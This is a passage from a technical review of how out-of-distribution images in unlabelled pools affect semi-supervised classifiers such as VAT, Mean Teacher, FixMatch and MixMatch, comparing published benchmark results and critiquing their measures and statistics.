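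weighted mean = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ

weighted variance = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − weighted mean)² / Σ wᵢ

With perfect weights, the cars in the earlier batch drop out of both sums. The mean returns to 0, the standard deviation to 1, and the gap between the animal values to 2. Zhao proves that this holds in general, but nobody knows the perfect weights in advance.

The method learns the image weights in two nested loops. The inner loop trains the network for a few steps with the current image weights. The outer loop then adjusts those weights to lower the loss on a clean labelled set. If reducing the weight of a car image would improve predictions on labelled animals, the outer loop reduces it. To avoid learning tens of thousands of separate weights, Zhao groups similar images into about 20 clusters and gives each cluster one weight. With this and other shortcuts, training takes 1.7 to 1.8 times as long as it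 does with the original method, compared with about three times for earlier reweighting methods.

Zhao also adds a term intended to use each example's uncertainty u:

uncertainty term = u(1 − w)²

Minimising this expression pushes the weight w towards 1, most strongly for the most uncertain examples. Zhao found OOD examples to be more uncertain, so the printed formula pushes their weights towards 1 more strongly, although the aim is to give them a weight of 0. The formula may be a misprint.

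On two moons, the repaired method reached 100% accuracy for both kinds of OOD point at every ratio, whether Zhao used a simple or a more elaborate way of calculating how the weights affect the trained network. The elaborate calculation uses an approximation with adjustable precision, and it did well only when that precision was high. At the lowest precision tested, its accuracy at a 50% ratio was 55.0% for distant points and 83.9% for close ones.

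The gains on images were smaller. When blended digits made up half the MNIST pool, VAT with the repair reached 96.3%, compared with 95.4% for VAT without batch normalisation. On SVHN, with five digits known and five unseen, the repair raised VAT's accuracy from 93.6% to 95.2% at a 50% ratio and from 92.8% to 94.9% at 75%. The standard deviations were 0.7 to 1.3 points, so both gains are only somewhat larger than the variation between runs.

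In the ablation on MNIST contaminated with clothing images, Zhao removed parts of the repair. Removing weighted batch normalisation lowered performance, even though the weights still applied to the loss. This fits the idea that an OOD example can do harm through the batch statistics even when its own loss counts for little. Removing the clusters also lowered performance, especially for VAT. In a test with blended digits, a clean labelled set of 25 images was enough.

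### Fewer places for useful examples

An OOD example also takes a place in the batch that an in-distribution example could fill. If a batch has 256 unlabelled photographs and half of them show vehicles, only 128 are left to train the network on animals. With a fixed number of updates, the network trains on each animal photograph half as often as it would without the vehicles.

This affects all three methods, and FixMatch too. FixMatch averages its unlabelled loss over the whole batch, including the examples its threshold rejects. If half of the batch is vehicles and the threshold rejects them all, the effect is the same as halving the weight on that loss.

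*Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that many earlier experiments confused this effect with direct harm. In those experiments, as in Oliver and colleagues', adding unseen classes meant removing known ones. The 2025 paper instead keeps the known-class images fixed and adds unseen-class images to them.

Out-of-distribution images can take batch places from useful unlabelled images. This can reduce or remove the benefit of unlabelled data, but it can't by itself explain a result well below the labelled-only baseline. With no useful unlabelled images and no other harm, the model would just learn from its labels. In He and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test with 1,000 labels, VAT's accuracy fell from 44.6% to 40.3% as they added all the available unseen-class images, while the baseline was 42.2%. The drop of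 about two points below the baseline needs another explanation, such as a shifted decision boundary or distorted batch statistics. The test doesn't fully isolate that harm, however, because known-class images still make up a smaller share of each random batch as the pool grows.

### A theory based on data curation

In *Semi-supervised learning with a principled likelihood from a generative model of data curation*, Ganev and Aitchison give a more general reason to expect out-of-distribution examples to cause damage. People carefully selected the images in datasets such as CIFAR-10, rather than sampling photographs at random. Ganev and Aitchison argue that this selection is partly why semi-supervised learning works on these datasets.

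A simple version of the argument starts with S people who each label a photograph. The photograph enters the dataset only if they all choose the same class. If the model's probabilities match the labellers' choices, then

probability of entering the dataset = Σᵢ pᵢˢ

where the exponent is the number of labellers, S. With two labellers, a photograph with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 has a 35% chance of getting in. One with 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01 has a 92% chance. An unlabelled photograph in a curated dataset therefore carries some information even without its label. Its presence suggests that people found it easy to classify.

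A model can use this information by assigning a high probability of entry to every photograph in the pool. The logarithm of that probability is at least S × log p for the top class, and at least −(S − 1) × entropy. Raising the first bound amounts to pseudo-labelling, and raising the second to entropy minimisation. Ganev and Aitchison derive both methods, and others similar to FixMatch, as lower bounds of this kind. Their account explains how a model can learn from unlabelled examples, which Grandvalet and Bengio noted is not possible with standard maximum likelihood.

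When a script collects the unlabelled pool from the web, nobody checks that each photograph clearly shows a cat, a dog or a horse, so a photograph's presence in the pool is no evidence that one of those labels fits. Pushing the model towards a confident answer is therefore unjustified, both for a ship and for a blurred animal that could be either a cat or a dog. The theory thus predicts that methods which reward confidence will gain less from uncurated pools.

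Ganev and Aitchison tested this on matched curated and uncurated datasets built from Galaxy Zoo 2, a collection of galaxy images that volunteers classified. Semi-supervised learning improved performance much more on the curated data. They also built a Bayesian version of semi-supervised learning from the theory, which reached 92.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, compared with 88.6% in the original FixMatch paper. The CIFAR-10 result doesn't test the prediction about uncurated pools, because CIFAR-10 is itself curated.

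The prediction concerns the size of the gain, and a smaller gain does not mean a result below the labelled-only baseline. An uncurated set of galaxies may also consist mostly of ambiguous examples of known types, with few from unseen classes. The theory covers losses that reward confidence, so it applies less to Mean Teacher or plain VAT.

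## How much accuracy do the methods lose as contamination rises?

The standard test comes from Oliver and colleagues, who trained a network to recognise six kinds of animal from 2,400 labelled CIFAR-10 images, 400 per class. They always drew the unlabelled pool from four classes and varied how many of those were animals. Huang, Sidhom and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Fix-A-Step* and list the classes at each level. The clean pool contains deer, dogs, frogs and horses. Then, one class at a time, aeroplanes replace deer, cars replace dogs, ships replace frogs and trucks replace horses. Birds and cats are never in the pool, so even the clean version covers only four of the six target classes.

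Oliver and colleagues ran five trials at each contamination level, using the settings they had chosen for their clean benchmark, which had 4,000 labels and all ten classes. In that benchmark the baseline's error was 20.3%, and unlabelled data lowered it by 2.5 percentage points with pseudo-labelling, 3.9 with the Pi-model, 4.4 with Mean Teacher and 6.4 with VAT. These gains roughly indicate how much accuracy each method can lose before ignoring the unlabelled data would be better.

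Oliver and colleagues found that all the methods lost accuracy when the unlabelled classes differed from the labelled ones, and that some had a higher error than the labelled-only baseline. They published these results in a plot, without a table. Huang and colleagues name VAT and the Pi-model as examples of methods that did worse than the baseline. Oliver and colleagues conclude that it may be better to pay for more labels than to collect unlabelled data barely related to the task.

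Huang and colleagues give figures for their repeat of the experiment. These are test accuracies, in per cent, for the unmodified methods on a single split of the data:

| Method | 0% non-animal classes | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labelling | 77.4 | 76.6 | 75.4 | 76.9 |
| Pi-model | 78.3 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 75.0 |
| Mean Teacher | 79.6 | 77.7 | 76.4 | 74.3 |
| VAT | 79.2 | 76.7 | 75.9 | 74.9 |
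| FixMatch | 86.4 | 83.2 | 81.6 | 81.1 |

Mean Teacher lost 5.2 points between the first column and the last, VAT 4.3 and pseudo-labelling only 0.6. Pseudo-labelling started as the weakest of the five methods but overtook Mean Teacher and VAT. It was still ahead with no animals in the pool, at 75.45% against 73.75% for Mean Teacher and 73.87% for VAT. FixMatch lost more than any other method up to the 75% level but had the highest accuracy throughout.

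### Added cars or missing dogs?

Each class in this pool has about 4,100 images. As the share of non-animal classes rises from 0% to 75%, the number of animal images falls from about 16,400 to 4,100, leaving only horses. As He and colleagues point out, such a test can't separate the effect of adding cars from the effect of removing dogs. In their 2024 survey, Guo and colleagues repeat the common view that mismatched unlabelled data can make a model less accurate than the supervised baseline. Lan-Zhe Guo, the survey's first author, also co-wrote the 2025 paper that disputes how earlier studies tested this.

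In the new design, CIFAR-10's first five classes (aeroplane, car, bird, cat and deer) are the seen classes and the other five (dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) are unseen. There are 100 labels, 20 per seen class. He and colleagues keep the number of seen-class images in the pool fixed and add a fraction r of the 25,000 unseen-class images.

This r differs from the contamination ratio, which is the share of unseen-class images in the pool. In rundohe's instructions for the study's code, *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on SSL Model*, the seen-class fraction is 0.2, or 5,000 images. At r = 0.2 the pool therefore has as many unseen-class images as seen-class ones, a contamination ratio of 50%. The ratio is 75% at r = 0.6 and 83% at r = 1.

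He and colleagues also ran the reverse test, in which they fixed the unseen-class images and varied the seen-class ones. The fixed number must be about 5,000, because where the two tests should coincide, their results for the standard methods agree to within 0.1 points. Together, the tests show what happens when unseen-class images join the useful ones and when they replace them. The figures are test accuracy on the seen classes, in per cent:

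| Method | 5,000 seen | 5,000 seen and 5,000 unseen | 5,000 unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labelling | 67.7 | 66.8 | 65.3 |
| Pi-model | 66.7 | 65.1 | 63.1 |
| VAT | 71.0 | 67.7 | 64.0 |
| FixMatch | 61.2 | 54.7 | 41.9 |
| FlexMatch | 77.0 | 71.7 | 62.6 |
| FreeMatch | 76.0 | 72.3 | 48.8 |

VAT lost 7.0 points of accuracy when unseen-class images replaced the useful ones, but only 3.3 when they were added to them. FreeMatch lost 27.2 points with replacement and 3.7 with addition. Across the six methods, the loss from replacement was between two and seven times the loss from addition, so the objection to the older experiments is serious.

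But every method in the table also lost accuracy when all the useful images stayed in the pool. Some of this loss may still come from fewer useful images in each batch. Extra seen-class images did not make up for the loss. VAT reached 70.1% with all the available seen-class images and 5,000 unseen-class images, slightly less than with 5,000 seen-class images alone.

A fixed pool size is still realistic for some purposes. He and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that developers usually have a pool of a given size and don't know how much of it belongs to unseen classes. If a developer can download only 50,000 photographs, each ship among them takes the place of a possible cat. If she already has the photographs and is deciding whether to remove the ships, the newer design fits her situation better.

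### Accuracy with the useful images held fixed

He and colleagues summarise each method's results with several measures. The slope comes from fitting a straight line to accuracy at seven values of r:

accuracy ≈ slope × r + constant

A slope of −0.063 means that accuracy falls by about 6.3 percentage points as r goes from 0 to 1. The worst step is the steepest fall between neighbouring values of r:

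worst step = smallest value of (change in accuracy / change in r)

VAT's accuracy fell from 71.0% to 67.7% as r rose from 0 to 0.2, so its worst step is −0.033/0.2, or −0.165. A method whose accuracy collapses suddenly can therefore score much worse on this measure than on the slope.

These are the main results for CIFAR-10 with 100 labels, where the labelled-only baseline was 61.7%. The accuracies are in per cent, and each is an average of three runs:

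| Method | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 | r = 1 | Slope | Worst step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labelling | 67.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 65.4 | −0.020 | −0.045 |
| Pi-model | 66.7 | 65.1 | 63.6 | 63.0 | −0.034 | −0.080 |
| VAT | 71.0 | 67.7 | 65.7 | 63.9 | −0.063 | −0.165 |
| FixMatch | 61.2 | 54.7 | 50.5 | 36.5 | −0.223 | −0.385 |
| FlexMatch | 77.0 | 71.7 | 70.4 | 63.8 | −0.107 | −0.265 |
| SoftMatch | 76.4 | 71.0 | 69.2 | 60.7 | −0.112 | −0.375 |
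| FreeMatch | 76.0 | 72.3 | 60.8 | 44.0 | −0.287 | −0.825 |

Pseudo-labelling and VAT stayed above the baseline even when 83% of the pool came from unseen classes, but VAT lost most of its advantage and fell behind pseudo-labelling, as in Huang and colleagues' experiment. FreeMatch did worst on both measures. Its accuracy dropped from 60.5% to 44.0% between r = 0.8 and r = 1, although the contamination ratio rose only from 80% to 83%.

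He and colleagues' results for FixMatch need more caution. Even with a clean pool, it did slightly worse than the baseline and nearly 16 points worse than FlexMatch. In Sohn and colleagues' experiments, with 25 labels per class and all ten classes, FixMatch got only about 5% of images wrong. He and colleagues used a different network, ResNet-50, and a much smaller pool, and their version of FixMatch was probably working poorly before they added any unseen classes. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, which had 400 labels per class, FixMatch was the most accurate method at every contamination level, so the fall to 36.5% isn't a general property of the method.

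On CIFAR-100, with 50 seen classes and 1,000 labels, the methods gained less from a clean pool, and the best were only about three points above the baseline of 42.2%. VAT started at 44.6%, was level with the baseline at r = 0.5 and ended at 40.3%. Pseudo-labelling fell from 42.1% to 41.3%, FreeMatch from 45.5% to 35.4%, FlexMatch from 44.3% to 31.7% and FixMatch from 44.1% to 17.6%. At r = 1, all nine standard methods in the CIFAR-100 table were below the baseline, some only slightly.

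The slope and the worst step don't compare a method with the baseline, so a method can look robust because it makes little use of the pool. Interpolation consistency training (ICT), which trains on blends of images, has a slope of almost zero on CIFAR-10 because its accuracy was about 62% at every contamination level. But its accuracy was also about 62% whether the pool held 25,000 seen-class images or none. Pseudo-labelling's line on CIFAR-100 is flat for a similar reason, since it gained nothing over the baseline with clean data.

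He and colleagues also misread one of their measures. They credit FlexMatch and VAT with high "best-case" robustness on CIFAR-10, quoting values of 0.166 and 0.111, but in their table those values measure how much accuracy fluctuates overall. The best-step values are 0.020 for FlexMatch and zero for VAT, so VAT's accuracy never rose from one contamination level to the next.

### Do unseen classes have to cause harm?

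He et al. conclude that unseen classes do not necessarily impair semi-supervised models and may improve them under certain conditions. Their main tables give this limited support. On CIFAR-10, all ten standard methods except ICT were less accurate at r = 1 than with a clean pool. On CIFAR-100, eight of nine were less accurate, though for ICT and the Pi-model the difference was under half a point. They also describe a declining trend for the vast majority of methods.

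The conclusion is better supported if "harm" means doing worse than the labelled-only baseline. By that standard, contamination did not harm pseudo-labelling, the Pi-model, VAT or FlexMatch on CIFAR-10. Even when the unlabelled pool contained only unseen classes, pseudo-labelling reached 65.3% accuracy and VAT 64.0%, compared with 61.7% for the baseline. The network may have learned useful features from these images, although Han and colleagues found no such benefit when they assigned unseen classes to known ones. Or the baseline may have been weak. Oliver and colleagues gave their baseline 1,000 tuning trials, whereas He and colleagues describe theirs only as ordinary training on the labelled set.

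On CIFAR-10, adding 5,000 truck images gave the largest improvement over a clean pool, raising FixMatch's accuracy from 61.2% to 71.0%. Adding 5,000 frog images instead lowered it to 50.4%. Adding handwritten digits from MNIST raised it to about 69% to 70%. But FixMatch's accuracy with the clean pool was unusually low, and even 71.0% is well below FlexMatch's clean result. Neither trucks nor digits helped pseudo-labelling or VAT, and trucks lowered VAT's accuracy from 71.0% to 60.6%, just below the baseline.

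Unsupervised Data Augmentation (UDA), a forerunner of FixMatch, improved more steadily in some tests. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy rose from 38.0% to 39.6% as He and colleagues added unseen classes, but it stayed below the labelled-only baseline throughout. On ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, it rose from 24.0% to 25.6% with 5,000 labels. Contamination generally had smaller effects on ImageNet-100. Pseudo-labelling began and ended at 25.8%, VAT fell from 26.9% to 26.3%, and FixMatch fell from 28.2% to 25.4%. The ImageNet-100 table has no labelled-only baseline, so it doesn't show whether the unlabelled data improved accuracy.

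Results on data other than photographs are mixed. On Forest, a tabular dataset, the accuracy of VAT and pseudo-labelling changed by less than one point. On AG News, a dataset of news articles, FlexMatch's accuracy rose from 73.4% with a clean pool to 86.7% at r = 1, but it varied erratically in between, with 95.7% at r = 0.4 and 80.3% at r = 0.5. A real benefit from unseen classes is unlikely to fluctuate this much, so the clean-pool result may have been unusually low.

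Unseen classes helped more consistently when He and colleagues tested ORCA and SORL, two methods that learn to recognise the unseen classes as groups of their own. As r rose from 0.2 to 1, accuracy on the seen classes increased from 51.2% to 68.2% with ORCA and from 50.2% to 72.9% with SORL. This fits Han and colleagues' finding that images from unseen classes can be useful if the network doesn't have to treat them as known ones. Pseudo-labelling, Mean Teacher and VAT have no outputs for additional classes, so the result doesn't apply to them.

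### What is known about Mean Teacher

He and colleagues tested Mean Teacher only on AG News and on Letter, a tabular dataset, and not on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-100. On Letter, its accuracy barely changed, from 73.9% with a clean pool to 74.0% at r = 1, while VAT's fell from 73.5% to 72.1%. On AG News, Mean Teacher's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 94.1%, a smaller loss than pseudo-labelling's fall from 96.0% to 86.8%.

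The evidence from images is less favourable to Mean Teacher. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, it lost accuracy at every step and lost the most overall of the three main methods. But the experiment removed useful animal images as it added vehicles, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from the vehicles. Mean Teacher also fell below the baseline in Zając and colleagues' test, but that test used distorted images of the target classes rather than unseen classes.

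The Pi-model, the method most similar to Mean Teacher in He and colleagues' tables, lost 3.7 points on CIFAR-10. Mean Teacher may lose a different amount, because its averaged teacher produces different targets. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, Mean Teacher started ahead of the Pi-model and ended slightly behind it.

### Tuning, random seeds and small label sets

A method may fall below the baseline because the weight λ on its unlabelled loss is too high. With the best λ for each pool, a method would seldom do much worse than the baseline, since a λ near zero removes most of the pool's influence except its effect on batch normalisation. Oliver and colleagues kept their settings fixed as contamination rose, and they acknowledge that retuning might narrow the gap. Huang and colleagues retuned methods that underperformed, using accuracy on a validation set (labelled images kept aside for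 choosing settings), but many methods still ended below the baseline.

Random variation makes some of these losses less certain than others. He and colleagues did three runs, each with a training set selected by a different random seed. On CIFAR-10, VAT's accuracy fell from 71.0% (standard deviation 0.5 points) to 63.9% (0.7 points), which is a clear loss. Pseudo-labelling's accuracy fell by only 2.3 points, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.3 points, so its loss is less clear. SoftMatch's final accuracy of 60.7% has a standard deviation of 6.4 points, which is too large to tell whether the method really fell below the baseline.

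He and colleagues give no such deviations for FixMatch, which had the largest gain on CIFAR-10 and some of the worst losses, or for CIFAR-100, where VAT ended 1.9 points below the baseline. But VAT's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell at five of the six steps, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the decline.

Oliver and colleagues had 400 labels per class, and He and colleagues had 20, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. More labels might protect a model by correcting more of its mistakes, but the studies also differ in their networks, classes and pools, so comparing them can't show whether more labels help.

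Few labels also make it hard for a developer to notice the damage. Oliver and colleagues estimate how many validation images she would need, using Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its true value. To measure accuracy to within p, with 95% confidence, it requires

n = ln(40) / (2p²)

images. For p = 0.01, or one percentage point, n is about 18,400. With 100 images, the bound guarantees accuracy only to within about 14 points. The bound is cautious, but a standard calculation for a model that is 62% accurate still gives a margin of nearly 10 points.

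Oliver and colleagues trained the methods on SVHN with 1,000 labels and found that a validation set of 100 images could not reliably separate them, even when all the methods were compared on the same images. Both CIFAR-10 studies with mismatched classes had far more labelled test images than a developer with so few labels would have. A developer with only 100 labelled images for validation could easily miss the seven-point drop in VAT's accuracy in He and colleagues' experiment.

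## Which contaminants do most harm, and can test accuracy hide it?

Most of the contamination tests so far took their unseen classes from the same image collection as the target classes. A pool gathered from the web can contain much stranger images. In *C-Score*, published in August 2026, Chen and colleagues compared six sources of contamination. They trained on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, kept all 50,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images in the pool and raised the contamination ratio to as much as 0.5. They tested FixMatch, FlexMatch, SoftMatch and DS3L, which was designed for pools with unseen classes and weights each unlabelled image individually. All four methods rely on pseudo-labels, so the results don't carry over to Mean Teacher or VAT.

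These are the test accuracies, in per cent, averaged over five random seeds. The ratio is 0.5 for every source except textures, where it is 0.1:

| Added images | FixMatch | FlexMatch | SoftMatch | DS3L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 79.2 | 72.7 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.5 | 64.3 | 60.0 | 61.6 |
| STL-10 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 64.0 | 62.0 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 70.5 | 69.4 | 68.8 | 70.2 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 67.8 | 70.5 | 68.3 | 65.2 |
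| Gaussian noise | 69.0 | 71.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| Textures | 73.3 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 73.3 |

The two near-OOD sources did the most harm to all four methods, and CIFAR-100 did more harm than STL-10. FlexMatch had the highest clean accuracy and lost the most accuracy, 14.9 points.

The textures row is weak evidence about the harm textures do, because the collection's 5,640 images were too few for a ratio above 0.1, and at 0.1 hardly any source did harm. FixMatch's accuracy with 10% CIFAR-100 images was 71.0%, almost the same as with a clean pool. With 10% house numbers, digits or noise it was between 74% and 76%. A few unlucky clean runs could explain this apparent improvement, since all of these comparisons use the same five clean runs, whose standard deviation is 4.3 points.

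### The class-concentration index

Chen and colleagues' main claim is that contamination can damage a model while its test accuracy stays about the same, which they call "accuracy masking". Their best evidence is an index of how unevenly the network spreads its predictions over the classes. To compute it, they average the softmax outputs over all the unlabelled images in a batch and take the KL divergence from that average to an even spread over the K classes:

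class-concentration index = Σ_c p̄_c log(K p̄_c)

where p̄_c is the average probability of class c. The index is zero when the average is perfectly even and log K, or 2.30 for ten classes, when every image goes to one class.

Suppose a batch holds 30 cats, 30 dogs and 30 horses, and the network classifies all of them correctly with full confidence. The average prediction is one third for each class, so the index is 0. Now add 90 cars that the network takes for horses. The averages become 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, and the index is

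2 × (1/6) × log(1/2) + (2/3) × log 2 = 0.23

With house numbers at a ratio of 0.5, FixMatch's index rose from 0.143 to 0.552, while its accuracy fell by only 0.8 points.

Chen and colleagues also tracked four other quantities:

- Pseudo-label entropy is the average entropy of the predictions on unlabelled images.
- Semantic drift is the distance between the average logits of a class's labelled images and those of the unlabelled images that passed the threshold with that class as their pseudo-label.
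- Gradient alignment is the cosine of the angle between the labelled and unlabelled gradients in the last layer.
- OOD filtration failure is the share of OOD images that pass the confidence threshold, divided by the same share for ID images.

In the house-number runs, FixMatch's drift barely changed (0.129 to 0.131) and its entropy fell slightly. Gradient alignment was close to zero in every run, clean or contaminated, so it is not useful as a warning. The evidence for hidden damage therefore comes almost entirely from the concentration index.

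### Is the damage real?

The cars in the example raised the index to 0.23 although the network made no mistakes on the animals. If a network spreads its predictions for the CIFAR-10 images evenly across the ten classes and puts every house number in one class, the index at a ratio of 0.5 is 0.63. FixMatch's index of 0.55 is lower, so the house numbers alone could have produced it, without any change in how the network treats CIFAR-10 images.

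FixMatch's test accuracy of 70.5% makes severe concentration among the CIFAR-10 images unlikely. If the index came from those images alone, a value of 0.55 would correspond to four classes sharing a single label, since 0.4 × log 4 = 0.55. The network would then get three of the ten classes entirely wrong, so its accuracy on a balanced test set could not exceed about 70% even if it made no other mistakes.

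The index is also not highest for the contaminants that did the most harm. STL-10 lowered FixMatch's accuracy by 8 points but left the index at 0.151, almost the same as its clean value. House numbers nearly quadrupled the index, though they lowered accuracy by less than a point. The index seems mainly to reflect whether the network treats the added images as similar to each other. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2021) reported a similar pattern with pseudo-labelling in *An Empirical Study and Analysis on Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning*. When they added photographs of scenes to a CIFAR-10 pool, most of the scenes' pseudo-labels went to the two classes that already had the most pseudo-labels.

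Computing the index on the CIFAR-10 images alone would settle the matter. Chen and colleagues know which images those are, because they need to for the filtration measure, but they don't report the index for them separately.

The claim that accuracy held steady is also weaker than it looks. The standard deviation of FixMatch's accuracy across seeds was 4.3 points on the clean pool and 5.6 with house numbers. If the runs are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the change extends from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 6. That range could easily include real damage, but variation between seeds would then be obscuring it, and more runs would reveal it.

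Also, each accuracy is the highest that the network reached at any point in training, whereas each index is an average over the last ten epochs. A network that reached 70% and then deteriorated would still appear in the table at 70%, so the final accuracy might reveal damage that the table doesn't show. A developer with only 40 labels also can't pick the best epoch by test accuracy.

The harm house numbers did to FlexMatch was visible in its test accuracy, which fell from 79.2% to 69.4%, with most of the drop occurring by a ratio of 0.3. Chen and colleagues also tried FixMatch on a harder task, all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, again with house numbers added. Accuracy fell from 43.2% to 39.2% as the index rose from 0.161 to 1.430. They describe the accuracy as "largely stable", but the standard deviations were 1.1 and 1.3 points, so the loss is clear. The result at a ratio of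 0.2 supports their argument better, because accuracy was still 43.5% and the index had already reached 0.578. But assigning all the house numbers to one class could account for much of that rise too.

So *C-Score* shows that a network can handle the OOD images very unevenly while its test accuracy hardly changes. It doesn't show that the network has become worse at its task. An accuracy test may still miss other damage, such as worse calibration.

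### False labels, diluted batches or batch normalisation?

At a ratio of 0.5, FixMatch's filtration figure was 0.022 for CIFAR-100 and 0.028 for house numbers. The pool contained equal numbers of each kind of image, so for every 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that passed the threshold, 22 CIFAR-100 images or 28 house numbers did. That is a small share of false labels for a loss of nearly nine points. In Sohn and colleagues' clean experiments, FixMatch did well even though 3.5% of the accepted labels were wrong.

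The figures also contradict Chen and colleagues' explanation that the threshold suppresses the far sources. At a ratio of 0.1, textures passed the threshold at 0.037 times the rate of CIFAR-10 images, while CIFAR-100 images passed at 0.014 times that rate.

I̶f the threshold rejected nearly all the OOD images, diluted batches are an obvious suspect.

 

Each update used 448 unlabelled images. Over 51,200 updates, the network saw each CIFAR-10 image about 460 times with a clean pool and about 230 times at a ratio of 0.5. This dilution may well explain part of FlexMatch's losses, since house numbers, digits and noise have little in common, yet each lowered its accuracy by 8 to 10 points. A run with 224 CIFAR-10 images per update and no contaminants would measure the effect, but the study didn't include one.

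CIFAR-100 images lowered FixMatch's accuracy by 8.8 points, while house numbers lowered it by 0.8. Dilution can't explain such differences between sources, because it is the same for all of them at a given ratio. Batch normalisation, which the network uses, doesn't explain the gap either, because images that look nothing like CIFAR-10 should distort the batch statistics most, and here they did less harm than the photographs.

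The remaining possible cause is the small number of false labels. A falsely labelled CIFAR-100 image can do more damage than a falsely labelled house number. If the network labels a wolf "horse", its predictions for dogs shift, whereas a house number shares few features with any animal. The filtration figures also cover only the last ten epochs, and the network may have accepted many more OOD images earlier.

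The figures may be unreliable. SoftMatch has no cut-off, so it isn't clear what "passing" means for it, and its value is 0.031 or 0.032 for every source and ratio, which looks more like an artefact of the calculation than a measurement. FixMatch's figures are also in doubt. A prediction with confidence below 0.95 has an entropy of at least 0.20. If nearly all the house numbers were rejected at a ratio of 0.2, the average entropy could fall to the reported 0.15 only if the entropy for CIFAR-10 images had dropped from 0.43 to about 0.14 or less. Either the house numbers made the network far more certain about CIFAR-10 images, or more house numbers passed than reported.

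### Ninety mismatched pools for MixMatch

*MixMOOD* (Calderon-Ramirez, Oala and colleagues, 2020), an older study, ranks the sources differently. It tested MixMatch, which has no confidence threshold. MixMatch averages the network's predictions over altered versions of an unlabelled image, sharpens the average into a more confident target, and trains on blends of labelled and unlabelled images.

The 90 scenarios combine three tasks, five sources of OOD images, two contamination ratios (50% and 100%) and three numbers of labels (60, 100 and 150). Each task uses five of the ten classes of MNIST, CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST. The pool always holds 3,000 images, so OOD images replace useful ones. These are the accuracies with 100 labels, in per cent, averaged over ten runs. Where a cell has two figures, they are for 50% and 100% contamination:

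| Unlabelled pool | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (labelled-only) | 55.9 | 44.5 | 70.4 |
| Clean | 78.1 | 47.4 | 76.0 |
| The other five classes | 76.9 / 74.6 | 47.2 / 47.2 | 72.1 / 71.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 73.9 / 73.2 | 47.3 / 48.0 | 74.5 / 72.8 |
| House numbers | 74.5 / 71.9 | 46.4 / 41.8 | – |
| Photographs of fashion products | – | – | 72.4 / 54.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 71.3 / 46.1 | 45.4 / 30.6 | 68.9 / 36.6 |
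| Salt-and-pepper noise | 73.5 / 52.4 | 45.5 / 24.6 | 70.8 / 29.7 |

Noise was the worst contaminant. MixMatch did worse than the labelled-only baseline in 17 of 18 cases when the unlabelled pool was pure noise, but beat it in 44 of 45 cases at 50% contamination. A contaminant's apparent similarity to the labelled data was a poor predictor of how much harm it did. For a classifier of small clothing pictures, a pool of fashion-product photographs was far worse than Tiny ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 mostly unrelated classes.

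Calderon-Ramirez and his co-authors therefore propose measuring the distance between the labelled and unlabelled datasets before training. They draw 80 images from each and pass them through a network pretrained on ImageNet, which gives 512 features per image. For each feature, they compute the cosine distance between a histogram of the labelled images and one of the unlabelled images, then add up the 512 distances. They repeat this with fresh samples and subtract the distance they get when comparing the labelled data with itself. A variant replaces the cosine distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. Two simpler measures use the distance from each labelled image to its nearest unlabelled neighbour.

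The cosine measure's correlation with accuracy was between −0.79 and −0.95, depending on the task and the number of labels. The nearest-neighbour measures correlated with accuracy nearly as strongly on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but only at −0.20 to −0.35 on Fashion-MNIST.

Each of these correlations rests on ten pools, four of which contain noise. On CIFAR-10 with 100 labels, leaving out those four changes the cosine measure's correlation from −0.95 to about −0.05. By this measure, the other five CIFAR-10 classes are slightly further from the labelled data than house numbers are, although house numbers did much more harm. On the other two tasks, the correlation without the noise pools is still about −0.8 and −0.9. A developer could use the measure to detect a pool full of noise, but would hardly need it for that, and on CIFAR-10 it did not help in choosing between pools of real images.

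### Why the rankings disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the different contamination ratios tested. Noise caused dramatic losses when it made up the whole unlabelled pool, which *C-Score* did not test. But the ranking of contaminants also differs at 50% contamination. Averaged over the three label counts, Tiny ImageNet did not lower MixMatch's accuracy on CIFAR-10, while house numbers and Gaussian noise each lowered it by about 2.5 points.

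The method matters as well. In *USE*, Chen and colleagues tested six methods on CIFAR-100 with the same two contaminants, Tiny ImageNet as the near source and house numbers as the far one. These are the accuracies with 200 labels, in per cent, averaged over contamination ratios from 0 to 0.8. The labelled-only baseline was 64.7%:

| Method | Tiny ImageNet | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labelling | 66.4 | 67.6 |
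| VAT | 61.8 | 70.3 |
| FixMatch | 65.7 | 67.8 |
| FlexMatch | 70.1 | 69.8 |
| UDA | 69.2 | 71.6 |
| MixMatch | 62.6 | 54.3 |

House numbers harmed MixMatch more than Tiny ImageNet did, but the reverse was true for VAT. With 1,000 labels, the differences were smaller but in the same direction. For all four methods tested on Yelp reviews, contamination with film reviews had almost the same effect as contamination with news articles.

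MixMatch's blending may be the reason. It can mix a labelled image with a picture of a house number or with noise, so out-of-distribution images in the unlabelled pool also harm training on the labelled data. MixMatch has no threshold to keep these images out.

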